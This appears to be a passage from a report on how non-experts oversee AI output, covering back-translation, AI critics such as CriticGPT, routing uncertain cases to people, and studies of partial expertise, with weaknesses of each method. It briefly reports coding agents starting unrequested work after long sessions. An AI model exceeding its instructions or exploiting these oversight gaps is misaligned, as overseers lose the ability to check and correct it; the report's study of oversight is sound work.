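One option is back-translation. The doctor has a system translate the text back into English, ideally a different system from the one that produced it, and compares the result with what she wrote. If she wrote "Do not take this with aspirin" and gets back "Take this with aspirin", at least one of the two translations is wrong. She doesn't know which, so some of her alarms will be false.

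A doctor who checks a translation by having it translated back will also miss errors that the second translation reverses. If a system translates "You may feel blue" word for word, the patient may read a puzzling remark about colour. A second word-for-word translation would restore the original sentence, and the doctor would see a perfect match.

Another option is quality estimation, in which a model scores a translation without a correct version to compare it with. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with back-translation by having physicians decide whether to give patients machine-translated discharge instructions. Quality estimation made the physicians better overall at relying on good translations and rejecting bad ones, but it often missed clinically harmful errors, and back-translation helped them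 detect more of these.

A likely reason is that a low score doesn't show the physician what changed. Back-translation gives her the changed instruction in English, so she can compare it with the original and use her medical training to judge how dangerous the change is. An administrator making the same comparison might notice the difference without realising that it mattered.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested people who spoke only the original language. Participants decided whether a translation was good enough to share, first without help and then with one of four kinds:

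| Help | What the participant sees | Better decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Marks on the parts that may be wrong | No significant improvement |
| Explanation | A language model's account of the translation's quality | Yes |
| Back-translation | The translation turned back into the original language | Yes |
| Question-and-answer table | Questions about the text, answered from the original and from the translation | Yes, with the largest gains |

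For discharge instructions, one question in the table might be how many tablets the patient should take each day. If the answer is two in the original and four in the translation, the doctor has found a problem without comparing whole sentences. Participants also found these tables the most helpful and the least tiring. But a table can't reveal an error that none of its questions covers. More generally, AI tools that point overseers to errors can't reveal the ones they don't check for.

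### Splitting a task into parts

The question-and-answer table replaces one hard judgment about a whole text with many easy ones. An overseer can do the same with other work, such as checking a long invoice by comparing each price with the price list and then adding up the lines.

The small checks together verify the whole invoice because she can judge each part correctly, the parts cover everything that matters, and she knows that correct parts combine into a correct total. A formal proof also meets these conditions, with the kernel checking each part, as long as the statement being proved is the right one.

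The dosing protocol may not meet the third condition. Suppose it cuts the dose by a quarter for patients over 80 and by half for patients with weak kidneys, and that a reference book supports each rule on its own. An 82-year-old with weak kidneys would then get 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of the full dose, which might be too little to prevent a clot. The administrator could confirm both rules and still approve a protocol that was wrong for this patient. Checking the rules also wouldn't reveal a missing one, such as a warning about another drug. To find that, she would need someone other than the AI to list what a protocol should contain.

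When there are too many parts to check, she can check some at random, as the conference organiser did with her schedule. If a share q of the parts is wrong and she checks n of them, then:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a share q of the parts contain errors, each check has a 1 − q chance of landing on a correct part, and the chance that all n checks do is (1 − q)ⁿ. This is the layperson's chance of finding no errors if she recognises every one she checks. If she recognises only a share c of them, the chance becomes (1 − cq)ⁿ.

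Suppose an AI system has copied 1,000 patients' weights from their records into a spreadsheet, and the administrator checks 60 random entries against the records. The table shows her chance of finding at least one error. The last column uses the 44% catch rate from EduPanel, the experiment with scores for teaching videos, to represent parts of an AI system's work that are harder to judge than a copied number.

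| Entries that are wrong | If she recognises every error | If she recognises 44% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 95% | 74% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 45% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 3% |

Sixty checks will very probably expose a system that makes mistakes often, so they are a good way to decide whether to trust the spreadsheet at all. But they can easily miss a single wrong entry, even one that would lead to a fatal dose, because the formula accounts for the number of errors and not the harm each would do. In the OpenAI manuscripts, one sign error invalidated three papers.

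A layperson checking a dosing protocol should start with the figures where an error could do the most harm, which a pharmacist could probably pick out in a few minutes. She should also check some of the others at random, because the pharmacist may not have thought of everything that could go wrong.

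## AI tools that point the overseer to errors

A second AI system could show the overseer where to look for errors, much as a pharmacist might pick out the riskiest figures in a dosing protocol for an administrator. This AI critic reads another model's output, flags the passages that seem wrong and explains why. The overseer then decides which flags to believe.

Suppose a critic flags the kidney rule and comments that half the usual dose may be too little to prevent clots. The administrator no longer has to search the whole protocol for a mistake, but she still has to decide whether the comment is right. That may take the same knowledge of pharmacology as finding the mistake herself.

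### OpenAI's early critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. It quoted parts of the code and commented on each. In one example, a program was meant to open files only from a folder called "safedir", and ChatGPT's code checked whether a file's location began with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that anyone could get around the check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way, such as "safedir2". Someone who can't program could follow that objection and even test it.

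OpenAI paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe them. The programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the critic on their ratings through RLHF. The programmers could rate the critiques well because they knew what the bug was. McAleese and colleagues feared that raters without this knowledge might struggle to tell whether an obscure criticism was correct, and a non-expert overseer has that problem with almost every criticism.

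CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs planted in code than human reviewers did, though the reviewers typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more bugs of both kinds, real and imaginary. Programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They contributed mainly by removing false bug reports, which is the part of the work a non-expert would find hardest.

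The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating that much for only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic was useful, but most of its flags did not lead to a much lower rating.

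### What a non-expert needs from a critic

To help a non-expert, an AI critic must raise few false alarms, make different mistakes from the model it checks, and give reasons the non-expert can follow.

False flags become a bigger problem as the AI being checked improves. Let p be that AI's accuracy, c the critic's catch rate and f its false alarm rate. Then:

share of flags that are right = (1 − p)c / ((1 − p)c + pf)

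The table assumes that the critic catches 80% of errors.

| Accuracy of the AI being checked | Flags that are right, if the critic flags 10% of correct outputs | If it flags 1% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 95% |
| 95% | 30% | 81% |
| 99% | 7% | 45% |

A pharmacist might dismiss a false alarm from an AI critic in seconds. An administrator without pharmacy training would have to send every flag to a pharmacist, reject a lot of good work, or start ignoring the critic.

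AI tools that review scientific papers vary widely in how many of their criticisms are valid. Carnegie Mellon University tested its own reviewing tool against two others on 78 papers. Its tool made 4.7 criticisms per paper, of which 95.5% were valid, while OpenAIReview made 18.6, of which 57.6% were valid. That is about 4.5 valid criticisms and 0.2 invalid ones per paper, compared with about 11 valid and 8 invalid. A specialist might prefer the longer list because she can pick out the valid criticisms, but a non-expert would probably be better off with the shorter one.

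The critic's mistakes also need to differ from the model's, and the earlier comparisons showed that even models from different companies often share errors.

Overseers can't always use an AI's reasons, even when they are in plain language. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed marketing and sales professionals an AI system's analyses of marketing data, with plain-English explanations of the code. The researchers warned them repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes and asked them to look for some. Participants still frequently missed serious flaws, many of which took no technical knowledge to recognise. They did better when the researchers divided each analysis into steps and listed alternatives to each decision, but they often struggled to reason through these too.

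A hospital could test a critic before relying on it. A pharmacist could plant errors in old protocols, count how many the critic flagged, and check whether its other flags were right. The administrator could then try to judge the same flags herself, to see whether she can follow the critic's reasons.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

An overseer who uses a critic still makes every decision. Hybridisation divides the decisions between the overseer and the AI, usually by accepting the AI's answer when its confidence is high and asking the overseer when it is low.

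In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations and reached a verdict. It repeated this 50 times for each sentence, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority verdict.

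The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 80.6% of the time by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Using people's answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on the sentences in this study, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

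They then tested which parts of the AI fact-checker's work helped people judge the difficult sentences. Unaided people were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had got wrong. People who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations were right on 79.3% and 64.0%. The second increase could easily be chance, but this evidence did not make people less accurate when the AI was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts scored up to 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

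With help from the search results and quotations, hybridisation reached 91.3%, clearly above the deference baseline of 87.7%. This is one of the few good results for lay overseers working with an AI that outperforms them. It suggests that a tool should show the evidence without the AI's verdict. By contrast, the freelancers in *Confirmation bias* had already seen the AI's answer, and they gained nothing from AI-written research questions.

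However, the quoted evidence stopped helping once people had practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Hybridisation still worked, but showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate.

### When confidence is a poor guide

Many people can learn to check a sentence against the web. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, using 1,886 questions on subjects from doctoral-level science to spotting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% on the test questions, and laypeople scored 49.9% by majority vote. The best human-AI hybrid scored 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini alone, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

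People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so there was little to gain. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions these were. On the questions about deception, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, so most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

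In the second, the model divided each question into about nine smaller ones and asked people to answer those it was unsure of. This helped with questions about long stories and with factual searches, but accuracy on the doctoral-level science questions fell by 41.7 points. The method also failed at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model might produce subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

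*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found more room to improve accuracy by combining human and AI judgments, but no reliable way to do so. The study collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a system that always picked the correct answer when either gave it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for combining human and AI judgments in each case, chosen after seeing the results, the hybrids scored an average of 0.3 points below the people or the AI, whichever did better.

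Help from the AI seemed to make people's errors more like its own. Groups working without AI help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw Sonnet's three most likely answers. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better on the questions Sonnet got right. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, the share that people recognised as unsafe fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the changes.

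The study also found that people's errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's and Gemini's errors did with each other (0.60). Laypeople working alone can therefore notice things that a second model would miss, which is a reason to keep them involved, but they may lose that advantage if they see the first model's answers before they decide.

### Guiding the work through small choices

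Critics and hybridisation come into play once there is an answer to check. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, involve the non-expert earlier. Their system helps someone who can't program to produce a requirements document, which lists what a new website must do. It works in four steps:

1. The user describes the website briefly, and the system turns the description into a tree of topics, such as core functions and visual design.
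2. On each topic, the system asks the user to choose between options or rank them. The user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know".
3. The system summarises the answers and revises the remaining topics to fit them.
4. After the last topic, a language model writes the document.

The researchers describe this as a sandwiching experiment, but language models played most of the parts. They wrote a target document for each of 37 real websites to represent what the user wanted. Another model played the non-expert, treating the target as its private wishes, and a separate model scored how many of the target's requirements the finished document met. People checked samples of the scoring criteria and the simulated answers.

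| Model writing the document | Requirements met after an ordinary conversation | After small choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is the relative gain for Gemini, from 35.9% to 55.4%. Nobody measured how well an expert user would have done, so we don't know how much of the gap to expert supervision the method closed. The small choices closed between 12% and 34% of the gap to a perfect match with the target.

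Only one real non-expert tried the system, on ten cases. The documents matched the target better as that person answered more questions. In one case, the user wanted a tool that warns when a website becomes slow. The system asked how sensitive the warnings should be, how to define "slow" and which regions to cover. The user chose the regions and accepted the recommended option for the other two questions, which is easy but leaves those decisions to the AI.

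The method suits questions that the user's own preferences can settle, such as whether a shop's website should show prices first. The right dose for a patient with weak kidneys depends on medical facts the administrator doesn't know. If the system asked her to choose between a half and a quarter, she would have to guess, and it would treat her guess as an instruction. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding, and say it isn't meant for safety-critical work.

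### The dispute over AI peer review

Before publishing a paper, a journal editor usually asks specialists to criticise it in peer review, then decides which criticisms matter. Editors know a lot about research, but they can't be specialists in the subject of every paper they handle.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared 134 human reviews of 124 papers with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to help authors improve their drafts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared each pair of reviews, with no labels showing which was human.

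*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) compared AI reviews with human ones. GPT-5.5 rated the AI review better overall in every comparison. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, compared ten pairs each and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews.

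In *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026), computational biologist Heng Li disputes the conclusion. He argues that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't judge the scientific depth of the reviews. He also objects to using one AI to judge another, because AI systems think alike. He finds that when studies asked authors or reviewers, they generally said human reviews were better.

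The author surveys are more mixed. In one that Li cites, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In another, from a conference that received about 23,000 papers, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories, but said the AI reviews' main faults were weak big-picture judgment, nitpicking and wordiness. Those authors didn't have to answer every point in the AI reviews, though journals normally require this. Li thinks they would have liked the AI reviews less if they had, and points out that authors may also favour whichever review asks for less work.

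King and Worthington anticipated some of these objections. The AI reviews kept their lead when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. GPT-5.5 made its main comparison from the reviews alone, but it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it could read the paper under review (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). Neither check addresses Li's point about the editors. The editors were judging criticism of work they hadn't studied closely, much as the administrator would be, and such a reader can mistake a superficial review for a thorough one.

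The lower rate of incorrect claims is better evidence for the AI reviews, because it doesn't rest on the editors' impressions. It suggests fewer false flags, but doesn't measure how many real faults the reviews missed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested this by inserting contradictions into papers, and found that current AI review systems struggled to find them. In a sample of 50, people rated about a third of the contradictions as disrupting the flow of the text, which should have made those easier to spot. Li, however, accepts that finding errors is a strength of AI, citing a study that planted errors in reports of clinical trials. The results probably depend on the system and the kind of error.

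The nitpicking Li complains about is a bigger problem for non-experts than for specialists, who can skip the trivial points. Non-experts need the critic to put the serious points first. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found that human reviews more often emphasised scientific framing and which revisions mattered most, while AI reviews more often emphasised explanation and explicit argument. An editor could receive thirty correct criticisms from an AI and still not know whether any of them justified rejecting the paper.

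King and Worthington did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers, and Turner notes that their results don't cover the decision about what to publish. Researchers could test whether AI reviews help with that decision by giving editors both sound papers and papers with known faults. Some papers would come with AI reviews and others with human ones, and the researchers would compare how often editors rejected the sound and faulty papers in each group.

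## Which kinds of partial expertise help

The editors who preferred AI reviews hadn't studied the papers closely, but they had partial expertise, meaning knowledge that is relevant to a task but not enough to do it. For example, an editor who can't follow the chemistry in a paper may still notice that the experiment had no control group.

Many overseers of AI have partial expertise, or can call on people who do. The hospital administrator could show the dosing protocol to a ward nurse who gives blood thinners every day, a statistician, or the technician who looks after the hospital's AI systems. None of them could have written the protocol, but each knows something the administrator doesn't.

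### Scientific training in another field

The GPQA science questions come close to testing whether a physicist with time and a search engine can check an answer about genetics. David Rein and colleagues, who published the questions in 2023, gave them to specialists in the subject and to highly trained people from other fields, who could search the web. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, the specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%.

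Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people either know an answer or guess, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. Part of this gap is deliberate, because Rein and colleagues wanted "Google-proof" questions, which a web search wouldn't settle. Outsiders would probably do better on the questions that come up in ordinary work.

The AI models that now outscore the specialists improved quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By October 2026, the best score on Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions, was 96.3%.

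The outsiders in Rein's study answered the questions themselves instead of reviewing an AI's answers. But suppose one of them checked a model's answer by working out her own and comparing the two. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and both spread their wrong answers evenly across the three wrong options, we can calculate how strongly her disagreement suggests that the model is wrong.

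| Model's accuracy | Chance its answer is wrong | Chance it is wrong if the outsider disagrees | Chance it is wrong if a specialist disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 61% | 65% | 80% |
| 96% | 4% | 4.7% | 9.5% |

When a model is right 96% of the time, an outsider's disagreement is almost useless as a sign of error. Even when a specialist disagrees, the model is right about nine times in ten. If the same tricks in a question mislead both people and the model, people's disagreement is even less useful.

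A scientist who can point to the step where the model went wrong offers much better evidence of an error than one who merely has a different answer. General scientific training might help them spot such errors, for instance mismatched units or a formula applied outside its range. GPQA scores don't measure this ability, so they may understate what a physicist could contribute as a reviewer.

### A neighbouring occupation

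The nurse may have less scientific training than the physicist, but her work is much closer to the protocol. Knowledge distance is the gap between someone's occupation or training and the domain of the task. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested how large a gap generative AI can help people overcome.

The experiment involved 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial technology company. Some regularly wrote articles for its website. Others were marketing specialists, who worked in the same department but had never written such articles. The rest were software developers and data scientists. Everyone first planned an article and then wrote it, and the researchers decided at random who could use AI. IG executives rated the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the averages:

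| Task | Writers | Marketing specialists | Technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Plan, with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article, with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.38 |

AI brought everyone's plans up to about the same standard. It also let the marketing specialists write articles about as good as the writers'. But the technologists' articles, which averaged 3.42 without AI, were no better with it.

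Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, use interviews with the participants to explain why. (Bojinov was one of the researchers.) The technologists treated the article as technical documentation, and their edits often made the AI's draft worse. They removed promotional language and calls to action, and made articles too short to do well in search engines. One cut large parts of a draft because he preferred articles that were "clear and direct". A data scientist who had never written such an article admitted to having "added random stuff" to make it sound more like marketing. Many others pasted in what the AI had written, according to Harvard Business Review.

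An overseer can miss errors or raise false alarms. Someone who pastes in an AI's draft without reading it catches none of its errors, while cutting a line that the draft needed is a false alarm.

However, the experiment measured how well people produced articles with AI, not how many errors they caught. Neither account gives a rating for the AI's drafts on their own, so we can't tell whether the technologists did better than they would have by accepting the drafts unchanged. The groups were also small, with about 13 people each if they were equal in size, so the near tie between writers and marketing specialists could hide a modest difference.

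Still, anyone who edits a draft has to decide what to keep, which is most of a reviewer's job. Olga Pirog, who used to lead IG's work on data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the marketing specialists knew what good content looked like but had no experience of writing it. The technologists could neither recognise good content nor write it. An overseer has to recognise good work but needn't produce it, so what the marketing specialists knew would be enough.

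The results for the plans suggest that distance matters less for some outputs than for others. To judge a plan, people only had to decide whether the topic and outline were good enough. An article contains hundreds of small choices about tone and emphasis, and the technologists didn't know which mattered. A distant overseer might therefore be useful for judging an AI's proposals but much less useful for judging its finished work.

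By this reasoning, the administrator should choose the nurse over the physicist. The nurse would probably notice if a protocol for one blood thinner called for a blood test that doctors use only to monitor another. But she might also strike out a necessary step because it was unfamiliar, as the technologists did.

### Knowledge of research methods

A statistician can often tell weak evidence from strong without knowing the subject. In Kovera and McAuliff's experiment, the judges with scientific training had some of the same ability.

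Psychologists have studied a related ability, predicting which published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the work. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to make this prediction for 27 prominent findings. Those who read only a short description of each study were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was.

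The extra information was a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the data are if the effect is real than if it isn't. One example read "BF = 4.6, which qualifies as moderate evidence". A Bayes factor of 4.6 should turn even odds into odds of 4.6 to 1, or a probability of 82%. Participants didn't have to work this out, because the verbal label gave them a rough interpretation. The eight-point improvement therefore measures how much a specialist's one-line summary helps people who don't know the methods, not how well they would have done with the raw statistics.

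People who read only the descriptions had little to go on except whether a finding sounded plausible. Judging by plausibility worked better than chance because counterintuitive findings are "the least likely to be replicated successfully", according to the researchers, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. An overseer of AI can't expect as much from this strategy, because a language model's wrong answers often sound plausible and some surprising answers are true.

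A later study, *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), compared people who knew more and less about research methods. It recruited 88 beginners and 98 people with more experience evaluating social science, who also did better on a statistics quiz. Participants judged whether claims from papers that hadn't been peer reviewed yet would replicate, discussed them with others, and then revised their estimates. The beginners classified 69% of the claims correctly and the experienced group 61%. The two groups were practically equal on a finer measure that gave credit for how close each estimate came.

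Neither group did much better than someone who assumed every claim would replicate. Other researchers carried out 29 replications with enough data to count, and 19 succeeded, so that assumption would have been right 66% of the time. The beginners got about one more claim right than that, and the experienced group was less accurate. Both groups' estimates were only weakly correlated with the results.

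Specialists can be too trusting as well. The same paper describes a survey in which experts predicted the outcomes of five replications of cancer research in mice. None of the five replicated, but the experts were right only 30% of the time about whether a replication would find a statistically significant effect. In other studies, experts bet on the results of 103 social science replications, and the market prices predicted the outcome correctly 73% of the time.

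Twenty-nine claims are too few to show that knowing about methods makes no difference, and predicting whether a claim will replicate is harder than recognising a particular flaw. If the developer of the dosing system had tested it only on patients with healthy kidneys, a statistician would very likely see the problem. She couldn't tell whether the dose was wrong for other patients, but she would know that the test gave no reason to believe it was right.

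### Being able to talk to specialists

Since 1972, the sociologist Harry Collins has been studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. In Times Higher Education's *Expert opinions*, he says of their field, "I can talk it, but I can't do it." He chats with them about physics over lunch and coffee, argues against their ideas and occasionally makes suggestions.

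Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists about their field without being able to practise it. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the work.

Physics World's *spot the physicist* describes an imitation game, a version of the Turing test in which all the players are human. An expert questions a sociologist and real physicists, and if the expert can't tell them apart by their answers, the sociologist has mastered the field's language. In the mid-2000s, a gravitational-wave physicist asked the sociologist Collins and another physicist seven technical questions. Nine more physicists in the field then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that Collins had written one. Seven couldn't tell which was his, and two thought he was the real physicist.

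Collins's *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* describes a more elaborate test with eight new questions, which this time were also answered by other kinds of physicists and other sociologists. Collins's marks were comparable to those of the gravitational-wave physicists and much better than the other groups'. This fits the GPQA scores, since the other physicists presumably knew more physics than Collins but less about gravitational waves.

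However, Collins did not have to find a mistake in either test. He had to know what the physicists think and how they would put it, but to catch an error in one of their calculations, he might have had to do the calculation himself. A language model could probably pass such a test in many fields and still make errors that a specialist would catch. Both tests also involved one unusually dedicated person, so they show that someone can acquire interactional expertise, but not how often people acquire it.

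This kind of expertise may support some judgment as well as conversation. The physicists once acted on one of Collins's suggestions, though he calls the occasion "extraordinary". He also compares his position to that of peer reviewers and managers of technical projects, who must make reasonable decisions about work they don't do themselves.

Interactional expertise would probably help an overseer by letting her ask better questions. An administrator who had spent ten years on the hospital's medicines committee might remember pharmacists arguing about how to measure kidney function. She could ask which measure the protocol used and understand the answer, which would protect her from approving a cut-off meant for a different measure. An hour of looking things up might not give her that protection. But this expertise takes years of contact with specialists to acquire and fades when the contact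 stops.

### Knowing how the AI goes wrong

The hospital's technician may know nothing about blood thinners but a lot about the system that wrote the protocol. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers about how they supervise AI agents that write software. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked for the same large technology company.

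The programmers had learned where agents tend to go wrong. One had noticed that an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for after half an hour to an hour of work. Another had found that an agent rarely recovered from a wrong turn, so it was better to stop it, improve the instructions and start again. Others kept lists of things the agent must never delete, or divided the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

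A non-programmer could learn many of these lessons. They help an overseer decide when to be suspicious and how to limit the damage, but not whether a particular piece of code is correct. Even the programmers tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," the programmer said. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when the results were similar, although different models often make the same mistakes.

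They also took shortcuts with code they could have understood. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on test results or skimmed a summary of the changes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of code that agents produce. The interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts let through. They also date from the summer of 2025, and the agents' typical faults have probably changed since then. Knowledge of those faults, unlike knowledge of kidneys, needs regular updating.

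### Untrained and experienced inspectors

An overseer can also learn what the AI based a particular verdict on. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps untrained people and experienced workers doing the same job.

Participants inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards from a Siemens factory, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. Next to each photograph, they saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI system's score for how likely the inspected board was to be sound. The researchers warned them that the AI could make mistakes. Some participants also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the AI suspected a defect. In a separate experiment, radiologists looked for signs of disease in 50 chest X-rays with the same two kinds of AI help.

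In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on sound items and their accuracy on faulty ones. The false alarm rates are calculated from how often people accepted correct predictions.

| Overseers and help | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people, score only | 65.8% | 7.1% | 81.4% | 95.6% |
| Untrained people, with heatmap | 79.1% | 4.8% | 87.6% | 95.6% |
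| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

The factory workers had almost 14 years' experience on average. Without heatmaps, they wrongly overruled the AI about as often as the untrained people did, but they caught many more of its mistakes. Untrained people with heatmaps reached nearly the same balanced accuracy as factory workers without them.

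Even so, the untrained people would have done better by accepting every AI prediction. The AI judged 97.5% of the boards correctly, while the untrained people's break-even accuracy with heatmaps was about 94%. But 73% of the factory workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

These catch rates have limitations. The AI's scores imply that it misjudged only five of the 200 boards, so each catch rate on the boards depends on the same five photographs. The researchers also dropped about half of the untrained people they had recruited, including those who approved every board, even though real overseers who do this stay in their jobs. The factory workers took part at their own workplace while the untrained people worked online, so experience may not explain the whole difference between the two groups.

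The task was also unusually well suited to laypeople. Senoner and colleagues chose circuit boards for the untrained group because a faultless board always looks the same, so anyone can compare a suspicious spot with the reference picture. Healthy chests differ from one another, and on chest X-rays the heatmap instead made radiologists more willing to accept the AI's predictions, including wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy still rose because most of the predictions were right. The fall in the share of AI errors they caught could be chance, as the AI misjudged only five of the X-rays. But it suggests that showing people what the AI looked at helps them catch errors mainly when they have something to compare it with.

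A dosing protocol is more like the X-rays than the circuit boards. The system could highlight the patient's kidney result to show the administrator why it had halved the dose, but she would have no example of a correct dose to compare it with.

### Trainees and specialists

More experience of the same work doesn't guarantee better decisions about when to overrule an AI. The professors in the ear-disease study were right less than half the time when they overruled the AI, but the factory workers improved results by overruling theirs. The workers could see that a component was missing, whereas the professors were trusting their own reading of an ambiguous image over a system that was usually right.

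People may also find it harder to gain the experience that makes someone a good checker. For *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy interviewed 14 people who run computer systems for organisations. AI let several of them work beyond their training. One, who describes himself as "not a programmer", now builds automated tools in programming languages he doesn't know. But participants said that checking the AI's work requires understanding the basics, and some had noticed interns who seemed to lack that understanding.

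People who run computer systems have traditionally learned by fixing routine problems, which they now give to AI. Pirog has the same concern about writers. "You cannot develop taste or judgment without doing the work," she told Harvard Business Review. Both accounts are impressions, and neither source measured whether people who trained with AI catch fewer errors. If they do catch fewer, a hospital that had AI draft all its protocols could eventually have younger pharmacists who were only partial experts in dosing.

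### Experts who don't use what they know

Full expertise doesn't ensure that people correct an AI's errors either. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment, published in PNAS Nexus in June 2026, with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece. The teachers saw a student's work with a deliberately wrong grade, either too harsh or too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that another teacher had given the grade, and the rest that an AI system had.

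Teachers corrected the lenient grades about as often in both cases, but they were significantly less likely to correct a harsh grade if they thought it came from an AI. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, the teachers who saw the AI label should have known as much about grading as the others. They could recognise an unfair grade but were less willing to correct it. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

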